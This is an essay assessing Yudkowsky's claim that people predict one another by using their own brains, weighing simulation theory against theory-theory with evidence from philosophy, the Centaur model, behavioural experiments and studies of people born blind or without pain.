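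Yudkowsky's view of mental words is closer to Gordon's than to Goldman's. He claims that you can reason about contemplativeness only by empathic inference, so the word seems to work as an instruction to simulate. Gordon suggested in 1986 that "Smith believes that Dewey won the election" is an invitation to simulate Smith and then say, inside the simulation, that Dewey won. Goldman thought simulation "distinctly unpromising" as an account of what such words mean because, in his view, attributing a belief to someone already requires understanding what a belief is.

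Empathic inference is also the kind of simulation that most needs defending. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, argue that people have used the word "simulation" for too many different processes. They accept that some of these clearly exist, such as "actual-situation-simulation", in which predictors use their own response to a situation they are really in. But they say offline simulation driven by pretence remains controversial. Predictors who aren't angry but pretend to share another person's anger are using this second kind.

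Yudkowsky goes beyond the offline model in *Sympathetic Minds*, where he treats mirror neurons as part of the brain's equipment for empathy. But even if the strongest claims about mirror neurons are true, they respond to actions that an observer can see. When Anna predicts that Frank will go into the café, she starts from his thirst and one of his beliefs, which she can't see, and he hasn't yet done anything for her to mirror. Mirror neurons could therefore support a simpler sort of simulation, but they wouldn't show that people run others' beliefs through their own decision-making.

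### The argument from complexity

Yudkowsky gives the argument in pieces, in the two posts on empathy. Put together, it has three steps.

1. A brain is too complicated for a human to understand by building a theory from scratch, the way people came to understand gravity.
2. People predict one another anyway, and in 2008 they did it better than any computer model.
3. So each person must be using something that already resembles the other brain, namely their own.

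This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if he has ruled out every alternative. He considers two. One is to invent a theory of the brain, which he thinks would take more than a lifetime. The other is to model the brain neuron by neuron, which would require far too much computation even for someone who had the theory.

Yudkowsky still gives the second reason. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author Nate Soares argue that people can't write new code to run in their heads that simulates another person's neurons, so to predict that person they have to tell their own brain "to be that brain" and see what follows. This argument leaves out any method between fully simulating the neurons and impersonating the person.

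*Sympathetic Minds* also limits the argument to human predictors. Yudkowsky first calls a similar brain the "only possible way" to gain insight into another mind, but then exempts AI. He compares a person in a dark room, who can't temporarily use their visual cortex for hearing, with a program, which can easily reassign its computing power. So complexity makes empathy necessary only for a predictor with human limits, who has one lifetime and a brain that can't be rewired at will.

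### Economy and relevance

Simulation theorists had already made related arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using terms from Goldman's 1989 paper, describes mindreading as "information-rich" under theory-theory and "informationally poor" under simulation theory. Gordon's argument from economy is that any stored laws about how others think would only copy the rules that people's own thinking already follows, so Anna would gain little by storing a law that thirsty people go into cafés.

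This argument from economy has a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's, because it gives a reason to prefer simulation, other things being equal, but leaves theory as a real possibility. Stich and Nichols reply that the advantage disappears when one compares the two accounts as wholes. They have a point, because someone who simulates can do without the laws but needs mechanisms to take the decision-making system offline, feed it pretend inputs and keep their own desires out.

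Another of Goldman's arguments is closer to Yudkowsky's. Children interpret other people quite well by the age of four to six. If they do this by applying laws, they must have got the laws from somewhere. Goldman says their parents can't have taught them the laws, because only philosophers have tried to put them into words, and "most children have no exposure to philosophers". If each child worked the laws out alone, as a scientist would, it would be a miracle if they all arrived at the same ones. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a lifetime is too short to invent a theory of the brain.

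Heal goes further and doubts that there is any such theory for people to know. She accepts that people know generalities, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but doubts that they have a theory from which they could work out what the specific beliefs p, q and r will lead to, given the specific desire s. Suppose Frank, still thirsty, sees smoke coming from the café window. Anna realises at once that he won't go in for a beer, although no law about thirst mentions smoke. She could add a law about smoke, but it could fail if the smoke came from a barbecue or Frank were a firefighter. To predict Frank by theory, Anna would need a general rule for deciding which of the countless things he knows will matter to him.

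AI researchers call this the frame problem, and Heal points out that the theory-theorist has to assume that everyone solved it "at the mother's knee". The simulation theorist only has to assume that Anna can tell what would matter to her if she were thirsty and saw smoke, even if she doesn't know how she does it.

Theory-theorists can reply that the knowledge is tacit, and Stich and Nichols observe that after three decades of work linguists did not have a good grammar of even one language. This is a good answer to anyone who argues only that the laws are hard to write down. Heal goes further. She suspects that no theory of this specific kind is within human reach, though she says she won't try to prove it.

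### A theory nobody had to invent

The first step in Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody could build a theory of the brain from scratch. Stich and Nichols reply to Goldman's argument about children that perhaps nobody has to, and their reply applies equally well to Yudkowsky. Small children learn the grammar of their language even faster than they learn to interpret people, and children in the same community end up with much the same grammar despite hearing different sentences. They also learn to predict how everyday objects move. In both cases, Stich and Nichols argue, the child must be using stored information, because there is nothing in the head to simulate with. Because these skills matter so much, natural selection has probably given children inborn knowledge or special ways of learning, and it could have done the same for understanding minds.

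Yudkowsky can't easily reject the idea of an inborn theory of minds. He believes that evolution has given every human the same complex machinery, and such a theory would be part of that machinery. It would also explain Goldman's miracle, and it is close to what Yudkowsky seemed to believe in 2001.

He could still argue that evolution was more likely to reuse the brain than to produce a theory of it. In *Sympathetic Minds* he says that evolution takes the nearest route rather than the best one, which he uses to explain how sympathy grew out of empathy. The same reasoning would explain empathy itself. Animals made decisions long before any of them predicted the decisions of others, so evolution could reuse the decision-making system they already had. A separate set of laws about how people decide would have been a second complex adaptation, and it would have had to change whenever people's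 decision-making changed.

That reply is plausible, but it turns the complexity argument back into an argument from economy, that simulation was easier to evolve. If linguists are right that children have inborn help with grammar, the harder thing sometimes evolves. This objection defeats the claim that a similar brain is the only possible way to predict another person, but not the more modest claim that people probably use their own brains for much of that prediction.

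### Predicting people without neurons

Yudkowsky contrasts empathic inference with modelling the other brain "neuron-by-neuron or atom-by-atom". No theory-theorist thinks people predict each other that way. A law about beliefs and desires can be simple even when the brain it describes is complex. Steve's trip to the grocery store can be predicted from one desire and two beliefs about bananas. Most drivers know that the car will slow down when they press the brake, though few could explain the hydraulics.

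He also says that you don't understand how brains work because "you can't build one". It's true that you can't, but this is the wrong test of understanding, because a theory can be good enough to predict where Steve is going and still be no help in building a brain.

*Dreams of AI Design* contains the beginnings of a reply, although Yudkowsky was writing about people who think they can design an AI because they have a mind. He argues that a word like "contemplative" doesn't describe any working parts. If someone says that cool blood makes people contemplative, you can predict what a contemplative person will do only by imagining being contemplative yourself. On this view, people who think they are applying a law about beliefs or moods are consulting their own brain each time they use one of the law's terms.

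This argument is persuasive for states that everyone has experienced, but less so for others. Someone who has never been drunk can learn from watching drunk people that they repeat themselves and overrate their driving, and can then predict a drunk person's behavior fairly well without being able to recreate the state in their own brain. If people can learn about drunkenness this way, they can presumably learn some things about anger this way too.

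Heal's argument is the better reply. It doesn't depend on neurons, so it still applies when the theory is about beliefs and desires. Simple laws hold only when other things are equal, and it takes something like a whole human mind to notice when they aren't. In this argument, the difficulty comes from how many things can matter to a thinker, whereas Yudkowsky argued from how many parts a brain has. He needs Heal's argument, which she left unfinished.

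### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Anna has to put the right beliefs and desires into her offline system before she can learn anything from it. If she needs a theory to choose them, Dennett's worry about the suspension bridge returns. *Simulation Theory* explains that Goldman answered Dennett by distinguishing two kinds of simulation. In theory-driven simulation, the predictor's knowledge of the target determines each step, as with the bridge. In process-driven simulation, the predictor only sets the starting point, and a process like the target's own carries out the remaining steps. This answers Dennett's worry about the processing, but not about how Anna chooses the starting point.

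Stich and Nichols discuss a case based on one of Gordon's. You are sitting in a restaurant when a stranger speaks to you in a foreign language. You can look for beliefs and desires that would make you do the same. He may speak only that language and want to ask you something, or he may want to impress you or make you laugh. Your offline system would produce the behavior from any of these, so running it doesn't show which is right. You narrow them down using what you know. If he is a dour man, he probably isn't joking. If someone made a rude gesture in front of him, he probably believes that they insulted him, but not if they made it behind his back. These look like small pieces of theory about how people form beliefs.

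Goldman and Gordon both let people fall back on their own view of things when the evidence leaves several explanations open. Gordon calls this default the "principle of least pretending", and it requires no psychological law. But people still need information about the dour man to set the inputs to their simulation, and some theory probably helps them do this, as Goldman's later hybrid account allows.

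Yudkowsky doesn't discuss how you know which state to put your own brain in. In his example, you already know that the other person is furious and why. The term "black box" fits what your brain does once it is in that state, but you have to choose the state first, and you can't always work that out from your own brain.

Heal describes a more radical form of the worry, in which even the processing would be a kind of theory. She starts from Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which says that you tacitly know a theory if you have a separate element inside you for each of its propositions, and these elements produce your conclusions in the way the propositions would imply them. Heal then imagines that you could unhook your own heart, give it pretend inputs and watch what it does. To predict the heart rate of someone who has just climbed three flights of stairs, you give the unhooked heart the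 inputs it would get from that climb, and it beats 120 times a minute.

The heart's size and the strength of its muscle each contribute to the answer, just as separate axioms would. If either changed, a whole group of your predictions would change with it. By Davies's definition, then, you have a tacit theory of hearts simply because you have a heart you can test. The same reasoning gives you a tacit theory of minds if you have a mind you can test. Yudkowsky's wording suggests this reading, since he says people use their brain as a "hypothesis", and a hypothesis is normally a piece of theory.

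Stich and Nichols avoid the collapse by asking where the information used for prediction is stored. If it is stored anywhere outside people's own decision-making system, they count it as a theory. If people predict by taking that system offline, they say simulation theory is right. They keep this rule even if, as Jerry Fodor suggested to them, the decision-making system runs on a tacit theory of decisions. Heal objects that this makes the answer depend on something trivial. By their rule, a spare mind used only for making predictions would count as a theory, but your own mind would not count as one if you briefly took it offline to make predictions.

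For Yudkowsky's purposes, though, the location does matter, because you can correct a separate store of information about other people without changing how you make your own decisions. If you predict them with your own decision-making system, there is no separate copy to correct. Heal herself notes that an inner model differs from ordinary tacit knowledge because it seems guaranteed to be true so long as it is similar to the thing you are predicting. Someone who unhooked their own heart to predict an octopus, which has three, would lose that guarantee without warning, whether or not we call the heart a theory.

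Heal avoids the collapse by giving up the picture of unhooked machinery. She compares thinking about other people's thoughts with thinking about what might happen. Nobody has one theory of the actual world and another of possible worlds. People who ask "What if the bridge is closed?" use the same understanding of bridges that they would use if it were closed. In the same way, she argues, you work out what someone who thinks the bridge is closed will do by thinking about closed bridges, so on her view there is no separate body of knowledge about thoughts for the simulation to turn into. Yudkowsky can't easily use this argument, because his claim is about what the brain does.

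### Centaur

In 2008, Yudkowsky told his readers that they couldn't build a computer model that "predicts other brains as well as you predict them", a claim that now needs checking. It supports the second step of his argument, because if nobody had managed to predict people from the outside, using one's own brain to predict them looked more necessary.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They collected the results of 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices, and wrote them out as text. Then they trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the original number.

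The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with existing cognitive models, which psychologists had built for particular kinds of task. They scored each model on the probability it gave to the choices participants actually made, with lower scores being better. Centaur scored 0.44 on average, the cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. This means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, and the cognitive models about 0.57. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that compared them.

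Centaur also beat plain Llama on three experiments that were not in its training data, and beat a cognitive model on the two where that comparison was available. In one experiment, the original researchers had replaced the usual spaceship story with one about magic carpets. Another offered three options where the closest experiment in the training data had two. The third tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

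None of this shows that Centaur predicts people better than people do, because it was compared with cognitive models, not with humans guessing what the held-out participants would choose. The closest test to that was based on an earlier study in which people predicted the moves of either a human or an artificial agent in simple economic games. In the role of a participant, Centaur predicted the humans with 64% accuracy and the artificial agents with 35%. Binz and colleagues report this as a success because the people in the original study had shown the same pattern. The test therefore measures how well Centaur imitates human predictors, including their weakness at predicting artificial agents, not how well it could predict if it weren't imitating anyone.

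Critics of Centaur mostly object to what its makers conclude about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and so can't lead to a unified theory of it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating a match in behavior as a sign that the model and the mind work alike. These objections don't affect the comparison with Yudkowsky's remark, which was about prediction. If anything, they give Centaur the same limitation as empathic inference. Yudkowsky says that using your own brain as a black box doesn't explain how the other brain works, and the LessWrong wiki entry *Empathic inference* repeats the point.

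According to *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone makes simple changes to an experiment or gives it absurd instructions. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, also reports doubts about whether the results generalise. Most people could make a decent guess at how a person would react to an absurd instruction, because they can imagine receiving it. If the critics are right, using one's own brain still has an advantage over Centaur in such cases. Centaur's training data are also mostly about learning and decision-making, with a strong bias towards Western, educated participants, and are little help in predicting how a particular furious acquaintance will behave.

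Centaur may show that one can predict people from stored information alone, since a neural network's connection strengths count as a theory in Stich and Nichols's broad sense of the word. Yudkowsky could reply that Centaur works because training has made it resemble a brain. Binz and colleagues did find that its internal states were better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of 94 people doing one of the tasks. In a second test, on five people reading sentences, the improvement was tiny and not statistically significant in any single layer of the model. A model could also predict brain scans without working like a brain, so this reply needs more evidence than the scans provide.

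A smaller result bears on whether people need such a complicated model. Binz and colleagues used an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. The proposed explanation was that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more good ratings. The researchers then replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules. On a measure where lower is better, the first formula scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the revised formula 71.7.

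A rule that fits on an index card therefore did as well as a model with 70 billion parameters, and the rule makes no reference to neurons. That is what a theory-theorist would hope for. However, the experimenters had already decided what could matter to the participants by giving them two products and eight ratings. Outside the laboratory, nobody makes that decision for the predictor, and Heal's question about how Anna knows that the smoke matters is still open.

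## What experiments show about the human case

If people predict one another by using their own minds to simulate each other, someone who has lost a feeling, or never had it, should have trouble recognising it in others. Psychologists can test this by studying people with unusual brains or bodies. They can also look for wrong predictions that nearly everyone makes, which are hard to explain if people predict others using the same kind of mind.

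### Fear and disgust

A rare disease destroyed both amygdalae, small brain structures important for fear, in a woman known as SM. In the 1990s, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues showed her photographs of faces and found that she had particular trouble recognising fear. She also seems to feel very little of it. In 2000, Andrew Calder and colleagues described a man, NK, with a similar pair of problems. After damage to his insula and some nearby regions, he often failed to recognise disgust in faces and voices, and on a questionnaire he reported feeling less disgust than other people.

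In 2005, Goldman and Chandra Sripada argued that these paired deficits favour simulation theory, and they made a similar case for anger. If people recognise fear by producing a little of it themselves, losing the ability to feel fear should also damage the ability to recognise it. If they instead recognise it by knowing that frightened faces have wide eyes, there is no obvious reason why they should lose this knowledge along with the ability to be afraid. A theory-theorist can say that the damage happened to destroy both, but this gets less convincing each time another emotion shows the same pattern.

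Reading a face differs somewhat from the offline simulation described earlier. Anna starts with Frank's thirst and works out what he will do, whereas someone looking at a frightened face starts with the expression and has to work out which emotion caused it. Goldman and Sripada considered several ways to do this. An observer might try out one emotion after another until one would produce the expression they see. Or the observer might copy the expression, which would produce the matching emotion, and then recognise that emotion in themselves. The copying might also happen only in the brain, without moving the face. Or the sight of the face might trigger the emotion directly.

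Adolphs and colleagues later tracked SM's gaze and found that she didn't spontaneously look at people's eyes, which is where fear shows most clearly. When they told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear rose to a normal level, although the improvement didn't last once they stopped telling her. The instruction can't have repaired her amygdala, and there is no sign that it restored her fear. So she could apparently recognise fear in a face without producing it in herself.

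A simulation theorist could reply that SM used a different method from other people once she was looking in the right place. That may be true, but her original difficulty no longer supports it, since where she looked explains the difficulty well enough. NK's case is still some evidence for simulation, but it is a single case, and his damage wasn't confined to one region. In a thesis reviewing the evidence on fear, disgust and anger, Yousefi Heris argues that recognising emotions isn't simulation at all.

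Even if Goldman and Sripada are right about how people recognize emotions in faces, their evidence covers only part of what Yudkowsky claims. His predictor already knows that the other person is furious and has to work out what that person will do about it. SM and NK had trouble with the earlier step of recognizing the emotion.

### Mirror neurons

Mirror neurons seemed like a way to fill this gap. Researchers discovered these cells in the 1990s in a part of the macaque brain that prepares movements. The cells respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches one. In 1998, Vittorio Gallese, one of the discoverers, and Goldman proposed that mirror neurons might be connected with simulation, hoping to explain how people "assign goals, intentions, or beliefs to the inhabitants of our social world".

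Rebecca Saxe pointed out that the monkey experiments were far from testing an understanding of beliefs. In one of them, the monkey watched a hand reach behind a screen. Its mirror neurons responded differently when there was an object to grasp than when the experimenter was only miming, although the monkey couldn't see the end of either movement, so the cells respond to more than the sight of a moving hand. In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) suggested a harder test, much like the one with Maxi's chocolate. The experimenter sees an apple on the table, and then something blocks his view. Someone takes the apple away while the monkey is watching, and the experimenter reaches for it anyway. If the monkey's mirror neurons encode why he is reaching, they should fire as they do for a real grasp, even though the apple is gone.

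Saxe also argued that the human brain handles beliefs outside the mirror system. Regions near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes become more active when people read stories about what a character believes, but not when they read about a character's appearance, or even hunger and tiredness. Researchers had identified other regions as the human mirror system. Saxe did accept that we can learn something about simple actions and some basic emotions from the mirror system, and she thought fear and disgust were the most plausible examples.

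Her doubts have held up fairly well. Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed ten years of research, including brain scans, patient studies and brain stimulation experiments. They concluded that the areas containing mirror neurons help with low-level processing, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not with inferring what someone intends. On this evidence, mirror neurons might help Anna see how Frank is holding his glass, but not infer that he is about to order another beer.

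The idea that a faulty mirror system causes autistic people's social difficulties is also poorly supported. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mirror Neurons*, early studies suggested that the relevant brain regions differ in autistic people, but later work has not consistently supported this.

Accounts of the current state of mirror neuron research differ. Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) describes a harsh backlash, after which the cells largely dropped out of scientific discussion, and reports that the "acrimony" still surprises Gallese. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?* (2025), a review of publications from 1996 to 2024, says the field has spread into other disciplines and become more cautious, partly because of Gregory Hickok's criticism. Neither presents mirror neurons as an explanation of how people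 attribute beliefs, so Yudkowsky's use of them adds little support to the mechanism premise.

### The argument from error

Saxe's main argument against simulation doesn't depend on evidence about the brain. In one example, someone rides an inner tube down a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above the pool, and people have to say where the tube will land. Seen from above, the tube would leave the slide in a straight line, but many people draw a path that keeps curving in the same direction. Almost nobody draws one that bends the other way.

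People who tested the question on a scale model would also make mistakes. They might start the toy tube badly or mark the landing place carelessly, but their errors would fall on all sides of the right answer. Saxe argues that errors in one direction are a sign of a false theory, and that people make such errors when they reason about minds.

One of her examples is an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of two dishes, one holding red and green beads and the other only yellow ones. Both watch someone move a bead from the red-and-green dish into a bag without showing it. The child knows the bead is green, but the adult doesn't. When the experimenter asks four-year-olds what colour the adult thinks it is, most say red.

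A child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who failed to set her own knowledge aside would say green, so neither would answer red. Saxe's explanation is that the children apply the rule "ignorance means you get it wrong" and conclude that the adult, who doesn't know the colour, must have picked the wrong one. The children weren't guessing, since none of them said yellow. The same rule happens to give the right answer about Maxi, because there are only two places to look for the chocolate, so getting it wrong means looking in the box.

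Adults seem to have rules like this too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and asked each to predict the other's answers. On average, people claimed as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouse to take the credit and avoid the blame. Students who had never met the couples expected this even more strongly.

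This is hard to explain by simulation. A husband who used his own mind as a model of his wife's would expect her to be about as fair as he is. Instead, he seems to apply the folk wisdom that people judge in their own favour, but apparently not to himself.

Saxe also mentions famous experiments whose results surprise nearly everyone. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, ordinary people kept giving what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Saxe says results like this would be much less surprising if people could simulate others accurately.

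Defenders of simulation theory usually reply that the predictors started from the wrong inputs. Saxe agrees that this explains some errors, such as the curse of knowledge, in which people overestimate what others know because they know it themselves. The curse of knowledge and the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinions, are among the clearer signs that people project themselves onto others. But Saxe says wrong inputs don't fully explain the errors about the beads or the marriages, because a simulation theorist also has to explain why the inputs are wrong in that particular way.

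This defence works better for Milgram than she allows. Readers who imagine the experiment have nobody giving them orders. They all leave out the same pressure, so they would all be wrong in the same direction even if they were simulating. Likewise, a scale model with too much friction would always make the toy tube land short. Systematic errors can therefore come from a model as well as from a theory, if everyone makes the same mistake in setting up the model. It is much harder to see what a four-year-old could leave out of her simulation that would lead her from a green bead to the answer "red".

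In *Mindreading* (2003), where they defended their hybrid theory, Nichols and Stich partly withdrew their earlier version of the argument. They had noticed that people are good at predicting some things, such as what others will infer from given facts, and bad at predicting others, such as biased decisions. They concluded that mindreading is probably simulation when it is accurate but not when it is inaccurate. Saxe disagrees, arguing that people use simple theories because those theories usually give the right answer, so accuracy does not prove simulation.

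Simulation theorists took a long time to answer Saxe in detail, and several authors cited her examples as a reason to prefer a hybrid theory. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, a later paper, offers new explanations for the adults' errors about rationality and the children's errors in tasks like Maxi's, and argues that simulation theory can account for the pattern of the errors as well as the fact that people make them.

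Saxe (2009) later added a different objection in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, using an example from Ian Apperly. A man stops at the gym on his way to work, finds it closed, and remembers that it's a national holiday. We understand at once that he had forgotten. But Saxe points out that forgetting a holiday doesn't feel like anything, even to the person who has forgotten it.

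This is more awkward for Goldman than for Gordon, because Goldman's predictor has to notice by introspection what state the simulation has produced. Someone can predict where the man will go by pretending not to know about the holiday and deciding to go to the gym. But to think that he *forgot*, they also need some understanding of what forgetting is.

### The lottery tickets

In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer published an experiment in which office workers paid a dollar each for lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Some chose their own card and others took the one they were given. Before the draw, an experimenter asked each worker how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had been given one. Another fifteen people, ten of whom had chosen their ticket, at first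 said they wouldn't sell at all.

All the tickets had the same chance of winning. Langer concluded that choosing a ticket gave people an "illusion of control" and made them think it was more likely to win.

Stich and Nichols saw that this experiment could test simulation theory, because most people don't expect its result. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, by Nichols, Stich and colleagues, explains the reasoning. If you predict people by applying a theory, a gap in the theory will make your predictions wrong, so you should miss the illusion of control if you have never heard of it. But if you take your own decision-making system offline, you should predict the right price whatever you know about psychology, because your system is subject to the illusion whether or not you have heard of it. The paper calls an ability that depends on such knowledge "cognitively penetrable" and argues that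 simulation can't be.

They therefore ran the lottery again, this time with observers. The observers watched a videotape of the experimenter handing out the tickets, the grammar questions that participants answered to pass the time, and the request for a selling price. They then got blank copies of the answer sheets and had to predict what the participants would write, including the price. The participants who had chosen their tickets asked for more, as in Langer's study, but the observers didn't predict the difference.

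Anton Kühberger and colleagues then tried four times to reproduce the original difference in prices and failed each time, which left no effect for the observers to fail to predict. The researchers suspected that the two published successes might be exceptions "in a sea of unreported failures to replicate", a passage that Andrew Gelman quotes in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). They concluded, more mildly, that the effect might exist but was too unstable to use as a test of anything else until someone found out what produces it. Prices varied a lot from person to person, and they might have depended on how the experimenter behaved or on the task that filled the time.

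Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, were not persuaded. They noted that Kühberger's participants were presumably Austrian, while the participants in the successful studies were American. More importantly, they argued that it didn't matter how hard the effect was to produce, because it had appeared in their experiment and whatever caused it was on the tape for the observers to see. Kühberger's group had also suggested that watching a real person might stop observers from simulating. Nichols and colleagues replied that people can usually see the person they are predicting, so if this were true, people would hardly ever simulate.

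The last reply is a good one, but the main argument has a flaw. Two groups can ask for different prices because, by chance, one contains more people who want a lot of money. The tape wouldn't show this, so nobody could have predicted it by any method. If that is what happened, the observers were right about people in general and the experiment counts against neither theory, so it matters a great deal whether the effect is real.

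*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021), the largest test so far, suggests that choosing does not give people an illusion of control. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. Those who had chosen their number and those who hadn't both bet 21 cents on average. To check that bets were a sensitive enough measure, the researchers ran another version in which some numbers were more likely to win and people knew it. In that version, people who could choose bet 25 cents, against 20 cents for those who couldn't.

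Researchers did find small differences when they asked people to estimate probabilities. With three identical boxes, one of which held a prize, people gave a box they had chosen a 35.6% chance on average, and a box they had been given 32.1%. But about three-quarters of the participants gave their box the expected one-in-three chance. The difference came from a minority who already thought certain boxes were luckier and picked those boxes when they could, so choosing a box didn't create the belief.

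These experiments measured bets, confidence and probability estimates, not selling prices, so Langer's price gap could still be real. Klusowski and colleagues suggest other explanations for it. People who choose a card may pick a player they like, or may expect to feel worse if they sell a ticket they chose and it wins. Either would be a normal human reaction that an observer might be able to simulate. If either caused the gap in the videotaped experiment, the observers' failure would still be a problem for simulation theory, but nobody has shown that either did.

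Nichols and colleagues found a better example after finishing the lottery study. People usually want more money for something they own than they would have paid to get it. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed students a mug with the university's logo and asked some of them to imagine owning it and predict the price at which they would sell it. They then gave everyone a mug. In one group, students who made a prediction expected to want $3.73 on average, but wanted $5.40 once they had the mug. Students who had made no prediction wanted $6.46.

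The students were predicting their own responses only minutes ahead, so D_self and D_target were as similar as possible, and the error must have come from the inputs. Imagining that you own a mug apparently doesn't affect you the way owning it does. Nichols and colleagues say that if pretence fails at something this easy, it's a mystery how simulation ever works. A simulation theorist could answer that people can pretend to have a belief much more easily than an attachment.

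This answer may be right, but it creates a problem for Yudkowsky's favourite example. If I am calm and imagine being furious, I may be about as accurate as the students were about the mug. I would predict the anger but underestimate what the furious person might do, even though our brains work the same way.

### Feelings one has never had

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky says that empathic inference doesn't work for emotions the predictor has never felt, and he treats it as the only way humans can understand other minds. Together, these claims imply that people can't understand feelings they have never had. He illustrates this with invented aliens, but some humans also lack feelings that nearly everyone else has.

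A few people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked twelve of them to judge the pain of others. They rated the pain in descriptions of painful events about as highly as other people did, and they could recognise pain in a face. But when they watched videos of people getting hurt without any reaction in the face or voice, they tended to underestimate the pain, and their answers varied more. Among these twelve, but not in the control group, how much pain a person inferred also depended on how emotionally empathic they were in general.

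A later brain-imaging study by the same group had similarly mixed results. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, seeing someone else's pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex both in people who had never felt pain and in the control group. Patients who scored higher on a test of emotional empathy also showed more activity in certain other regions. Another review, *Pain suffering and the self*, reports that people born unable to feel pain still feel distress when they see pictures of injuries. It suggests that thinking about other people's painful experiences can produce this distress.

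People born without pain can therefore understand a good deal about it. They have presumably learned from other people, who cry out, complain, and warn them about hot stoves, and this is the kind of knowledge theory-theorists have in mind. But people born without pain do less well when the injury is their only clue, whereas most people can imagine the injury happening to themselves. So the results suggest that simulation also plays a part, though a smaller one than Yudkowsky gave it.

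The patients may also be simulating pain with feelings they do know, such as being frightened or upset. If so, they are still using their own minds as a model, but they need to know that pain is unpleasant before they can choose the right substitute.

*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) compared healthy people with people who had lost sensation later in life through functionally complete spinal cord injuries at chest level. The injured people scored lower on questionnaires about taking other people's perspective and feeling concern for them. However, they had felt pain before the injury, and many people with such injuries still have chronic pain, which the study linked to being less inclined to help others. The questionnaires also measure how people say they usually behave, not whether they judge others correctly.

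People born blind provide a similar test. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* explains that they lack two possible sources of knowledge about minds. They can't watch other people's faces and movements, and they have no experience of seeing to draw on when imagining what someone else sees.

In 2009, Marina Bedny and colleagues, including Saxe, scanned the brains of adults blind from birth while they listened to stories in which a character came to believe something by either seeing or hearing it. The blind listeners used the same brain regions as sighted people to think about these beliefs. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* takes this as evidence that people can develop normal mindreading without any visual experience. If sighted people understood a character's seeing mainly by reliving their own, one might expect blind people to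 need a different method. The scans showed no sign of one, but they don't rule it out, because two people can use the same brain region in different ways.

The research on blind children is less clear. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found that children with various visual impairments understood other minds effectively on verbal tasks. It suggests that they may have used language to make up for what they couldn't see. But many of the children were fairly old, so the study could have missed a delay at an earlier age.

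*Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that totally blind children scored significantly lower than sighted children on false-belief tasks, with legally blind children in between. The study tested children aged seven to ten, of whom 60 had normal sight, 33 were legally blind and 23 were totally blind. The size of the gap between totally blind and sighted children depended on the children's verbal ability.

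The blind children seem to have had fewer chances to learn how other people come to know things, and language seems to have given them another way to find out. A simulation theorist could say instead that they had less experience of their own to work with. That seems less likely, because a false-belief task mostly requires a child to keep track of who knows what, and a blind child has plenty of experience of not knowing things. Under either explanation, many blind adults come to understand a form of experience they have never had.

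People born blind or without pain often don't need to know what it is like to see or to hurt in order to predict what others will do. The experiments don't show that they do know, and Yudkowsky may be right that nobody can learn this from a description. But a blind woman knows that her sighted friend won't find his keys in a dark room, and that he'll probably turn on the light. She doesn't need to have *antled*, to use Yudkowsky's word, to make a decent guess about antling if she has lived among people who do it and talk about it.

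### How much of the premise survives

Saxe describes several ways of combining simulation with theory. People might use the two separately, with simulation in some situations and theory in others. She prefers the view that they work together. Theory helps you choose the inputs, as with the stranger in the restaurant, but it also influences what you consider a reasonable response, so your brain is no longer quite a black box. She adds that an automatic sense that other people's bodies are like their own may help children build the theory.

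A mixture of simulation and theory fits the experiments better than either account alone. It allows for the husband who simulates his wife's annoyance about the dishes but relies on a cynical rule to predict whom she will blame. It also explains how people born without pain can do well with a description of an injury and worse with a silent video. But after the fact, such a mixture can fit almost any result. The experiments don't measure how much of everyday prediction relies on each part, so Goldman's question about how often is "often" remains unanswered.

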